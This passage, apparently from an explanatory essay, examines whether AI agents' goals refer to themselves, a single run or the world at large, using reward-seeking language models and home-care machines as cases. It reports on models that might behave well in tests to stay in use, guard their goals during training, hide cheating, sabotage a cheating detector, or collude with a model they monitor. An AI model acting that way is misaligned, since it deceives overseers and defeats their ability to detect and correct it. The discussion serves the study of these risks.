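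The utility function in this model evaluates histories of actions and observations. If those observations count as success in themselves, an agent that wants headlines announcing peace can succeed by bribing an editor, however faithfully it preserves its goal. To represent Anna's goal, a history would have to count only as evidence of what is happening in the world, and a headline the agent had paid for would be no evidence of peace.

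### This run or every run?

Since 2026, researchers have asked whether today's language models acquire goals that implicitly refer to the model that holds them. A company can run thousands of separate instances of a model from one set of weights, the numbers the model learns in training. In each episode of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. If a model came to value reward for its own sake, "my reward" might mean the reward for this episode or the reward for every instance with the same weights.

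*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* compares models that care only about reward in the current episode with models that care about reward in other episodes. The first kind would lose nothing if its developers stopped using it afterwards, so it would have little reason to hide its behaviour from them. The second kind might behave well during tests to stay in use, and its instances might help one another.

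What models learn before reinforcement learning gives the wider goal some support. Their training texts usually refer to an AI by one name, as if all its instances were one individual, and developers also try to give a model a consistent character.

Training can instead discourage the wider goal when episodes affect each other. Some developers may train a model to report honestly, in a second episode, whether it cheated in the first. A model with the wider goal might conceal the cheating so that developers don't fix the loophole, and so get less reward for its report. Similarly, an instance that neglected its own programming task to help another would score worse if the grader marked each task separately. But a model might learn to act against its wider goal during training so as to keep it, which the post calls goal-guarding. For reward-seeking models in the near future, the post's tentative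 expert judgment is a 55 per cent chance of the narrow goal, 25 per cent of a wider goal that the model guards, and 20 per cent of a wider goal that it doesn't.

The safety researcher Alex Meinke has disputed two arguments for expecting indexical goals. One appeals to persona selection. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models first learn to simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Meinke replies that the same reasoning could favour goals about the real world over goals about the current run.

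The other argument is that training several agents together forces each to look after its own reward. Meinke finds this plausible but thinks a different kind of training is now much more common. In that training, an agent with a long task may send parts of it to other instances of itself, or continue from a summary when its working memory is full. It does better if it treats those other instances as itself.

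The two sides partly disagree about how developers assign reward. Suppose an instance can give up 1 point on its own task so that another instance gains 3. Training discourages this help if the grader rewards each task separately, but encourages it if the grader rewards the finished project. So the same kind of teamwork could produce either an agent-relative or an agent-neutral goal.

Meinke and the post both cite one experiment in which researchers deliberately produced a model that cheated to get reward, then asked it to write instructions for a program that detects cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the instructions, even though the detector wouldn't be used in that episode. Meinke calls this mild evidence that the model valued reward for its future instances too. The post calls the evidence limited because the researchers had built the model to cheat. A model might also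 sabotage a detector simply because it had learned to act like a cheat.

Even if Meinke is right about this model, its goal would not be agent-neutral. A model that wants reward for future instances *of itself* is like Beatriz, whose compatriots share her aim. Its instances would agree with each other, but not with another company's model that wanted reward for its own future instances.

Other experiments have studied what models identify with when someone tells them who they are. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI can coherently identify with a single instance, a set of weights or a persona, and reports that changing this boundary sometimes alters a model's behaviour as much as changing its goals. In *Models differ in identity propensities*, researchers gave 15 models one of seven identities and asked them to rate the others as replacements, on a scale from −2 to +2. The models generally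 liked identities with natural boundaries and disliked less natural ones. They rated an identity based on the weights and a paraphrase of it almost the same, so they weren't just responding to the wording. But *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* found that models sometimes kept a contradictory identity even when they could switch to a coherent one, though this tendency was weaker in more capable models.

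These experiments show that a prompt can influence what a model treats as "I", but not what goals the model acquired in training. Dai's copying example suggests a more direct test, in which researchers let a model choose between 1 point for its current run, 2 points for another run of the same weights, and 3 points for a run of a different company's model. A model that cared only about its present reward would choose the first option, one that cared about its own instances would choose the second, and one that cared about reward whoever got it would choose the third. A model trying to keep training from changing its goal might still choose the first option while it thought it was in training.

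### A machine to look after Dirk

Suppose Dirk, an old man, is about to get a machine to look after him at home. Its designers could give it a goal about the world ("that patients are well"), a centred goal ("that my patient is well"), or a goal that names someone ("that Dirk is well"). While there is only one machine and one patient, all three goals may lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when a second machine with the same program looks after a woman called Lena.

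| Situation | "Patients are well" | "My patient is well" | "Dirk is well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patients need ordinary care | Both machines are concerned with both patients | Each machine is concerned with its own patient | Both machines are concerned only with Dirk |
| One dose of medicine is left, and Lena needs it more | Both want Lena to have it | Each wants it for its own patient | Both want Dirk to have it |
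| A clerk has swapped the machines by mistake | Their aims stay the same | Each now has the other patient | Both still aim to help Dirk |

The centred goal is the easiest to mass-produce, because every thermostat can have the same instruction to keep *this* room at 20 degrees, without anyone entering an address. The centred goal also divides the work sensibly as long as there is enough medicine. The named goal still works after a mix-up, but the designers have to enter a different name in each machine and tell it how to recognise the right Dirk.

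An agent whose goal refers to it by name can also behave selfishly even though the content of the goal isn't selfish. If designers gave machine 4471 the goal that machine 4471 keep running, it would look as selfish as any animal. But an exact copy would have the same goal, so it would sacrifice itself to save the original. A copy of Dai's second kind of agent would do the same if its built-in description fits only the original.

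The goal about patients in general avoids the competition over medicine, but it is harder to specify because the designers have to define who counts as a patient and how to compare one patient's needs with another's. The machines must also know where they are to act on this goal, just as Anna had to know which library she was in.

Agreement between copies isn't always an advantage. Developers may use one model to watch another for dangerous behaviour, and both may come from the same original model. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes several criteria for whether two actions come from the same AI, such as shared weights or a shared working context, because the answer matters for collusion. If the watcher shares the other model's goal, it has a reason to hide that model's misbehaviour. A watcher that cares only about its own score for catching misbehaviour has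 no such reason, but it may have a reason to raise false alarms.

The designers of Dirk's machine could combine the two kinds of goal by giving both machines the goal that patients be well and assigning each machine to one patient, on the theory that patients do best when one machine knows them thoroughly. "Look after my patient" would then be a means to that goal, and each machine would set it aside when following it no longer served patients in general. When only one dose was left, the machine in Dirk's house would send it to Lena, so Dirk might reasonably prefer a machine with the centred goal.
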